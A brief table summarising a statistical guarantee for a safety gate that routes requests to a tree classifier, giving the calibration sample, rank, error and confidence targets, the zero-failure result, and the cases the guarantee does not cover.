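| Population | Requests that the gate sends to the tree, out of all requests received in October 2026 |
| Calibration set | 450 requests drawn at random and not used in training, of which the gate sent n = 300 to the tree |
| Rank | r = 1, so no unsafe request is tolerated at n = 300 |
| Guarantee | ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, for the error among requests sent to the tree |
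| Result | 0 unsafe requests in 300, with an upper limit of 1.5% after the correction for five thresholds |
| Choices made after seeing the calibration data | One of the five thresholds, and nothing else |
| Meaning for 1,000 uses | At the guaranteed limit, 20 unsafe requests on average |
| Not covered | Single requests, particular groups of requests, and requests that differ from those of October 2026 |
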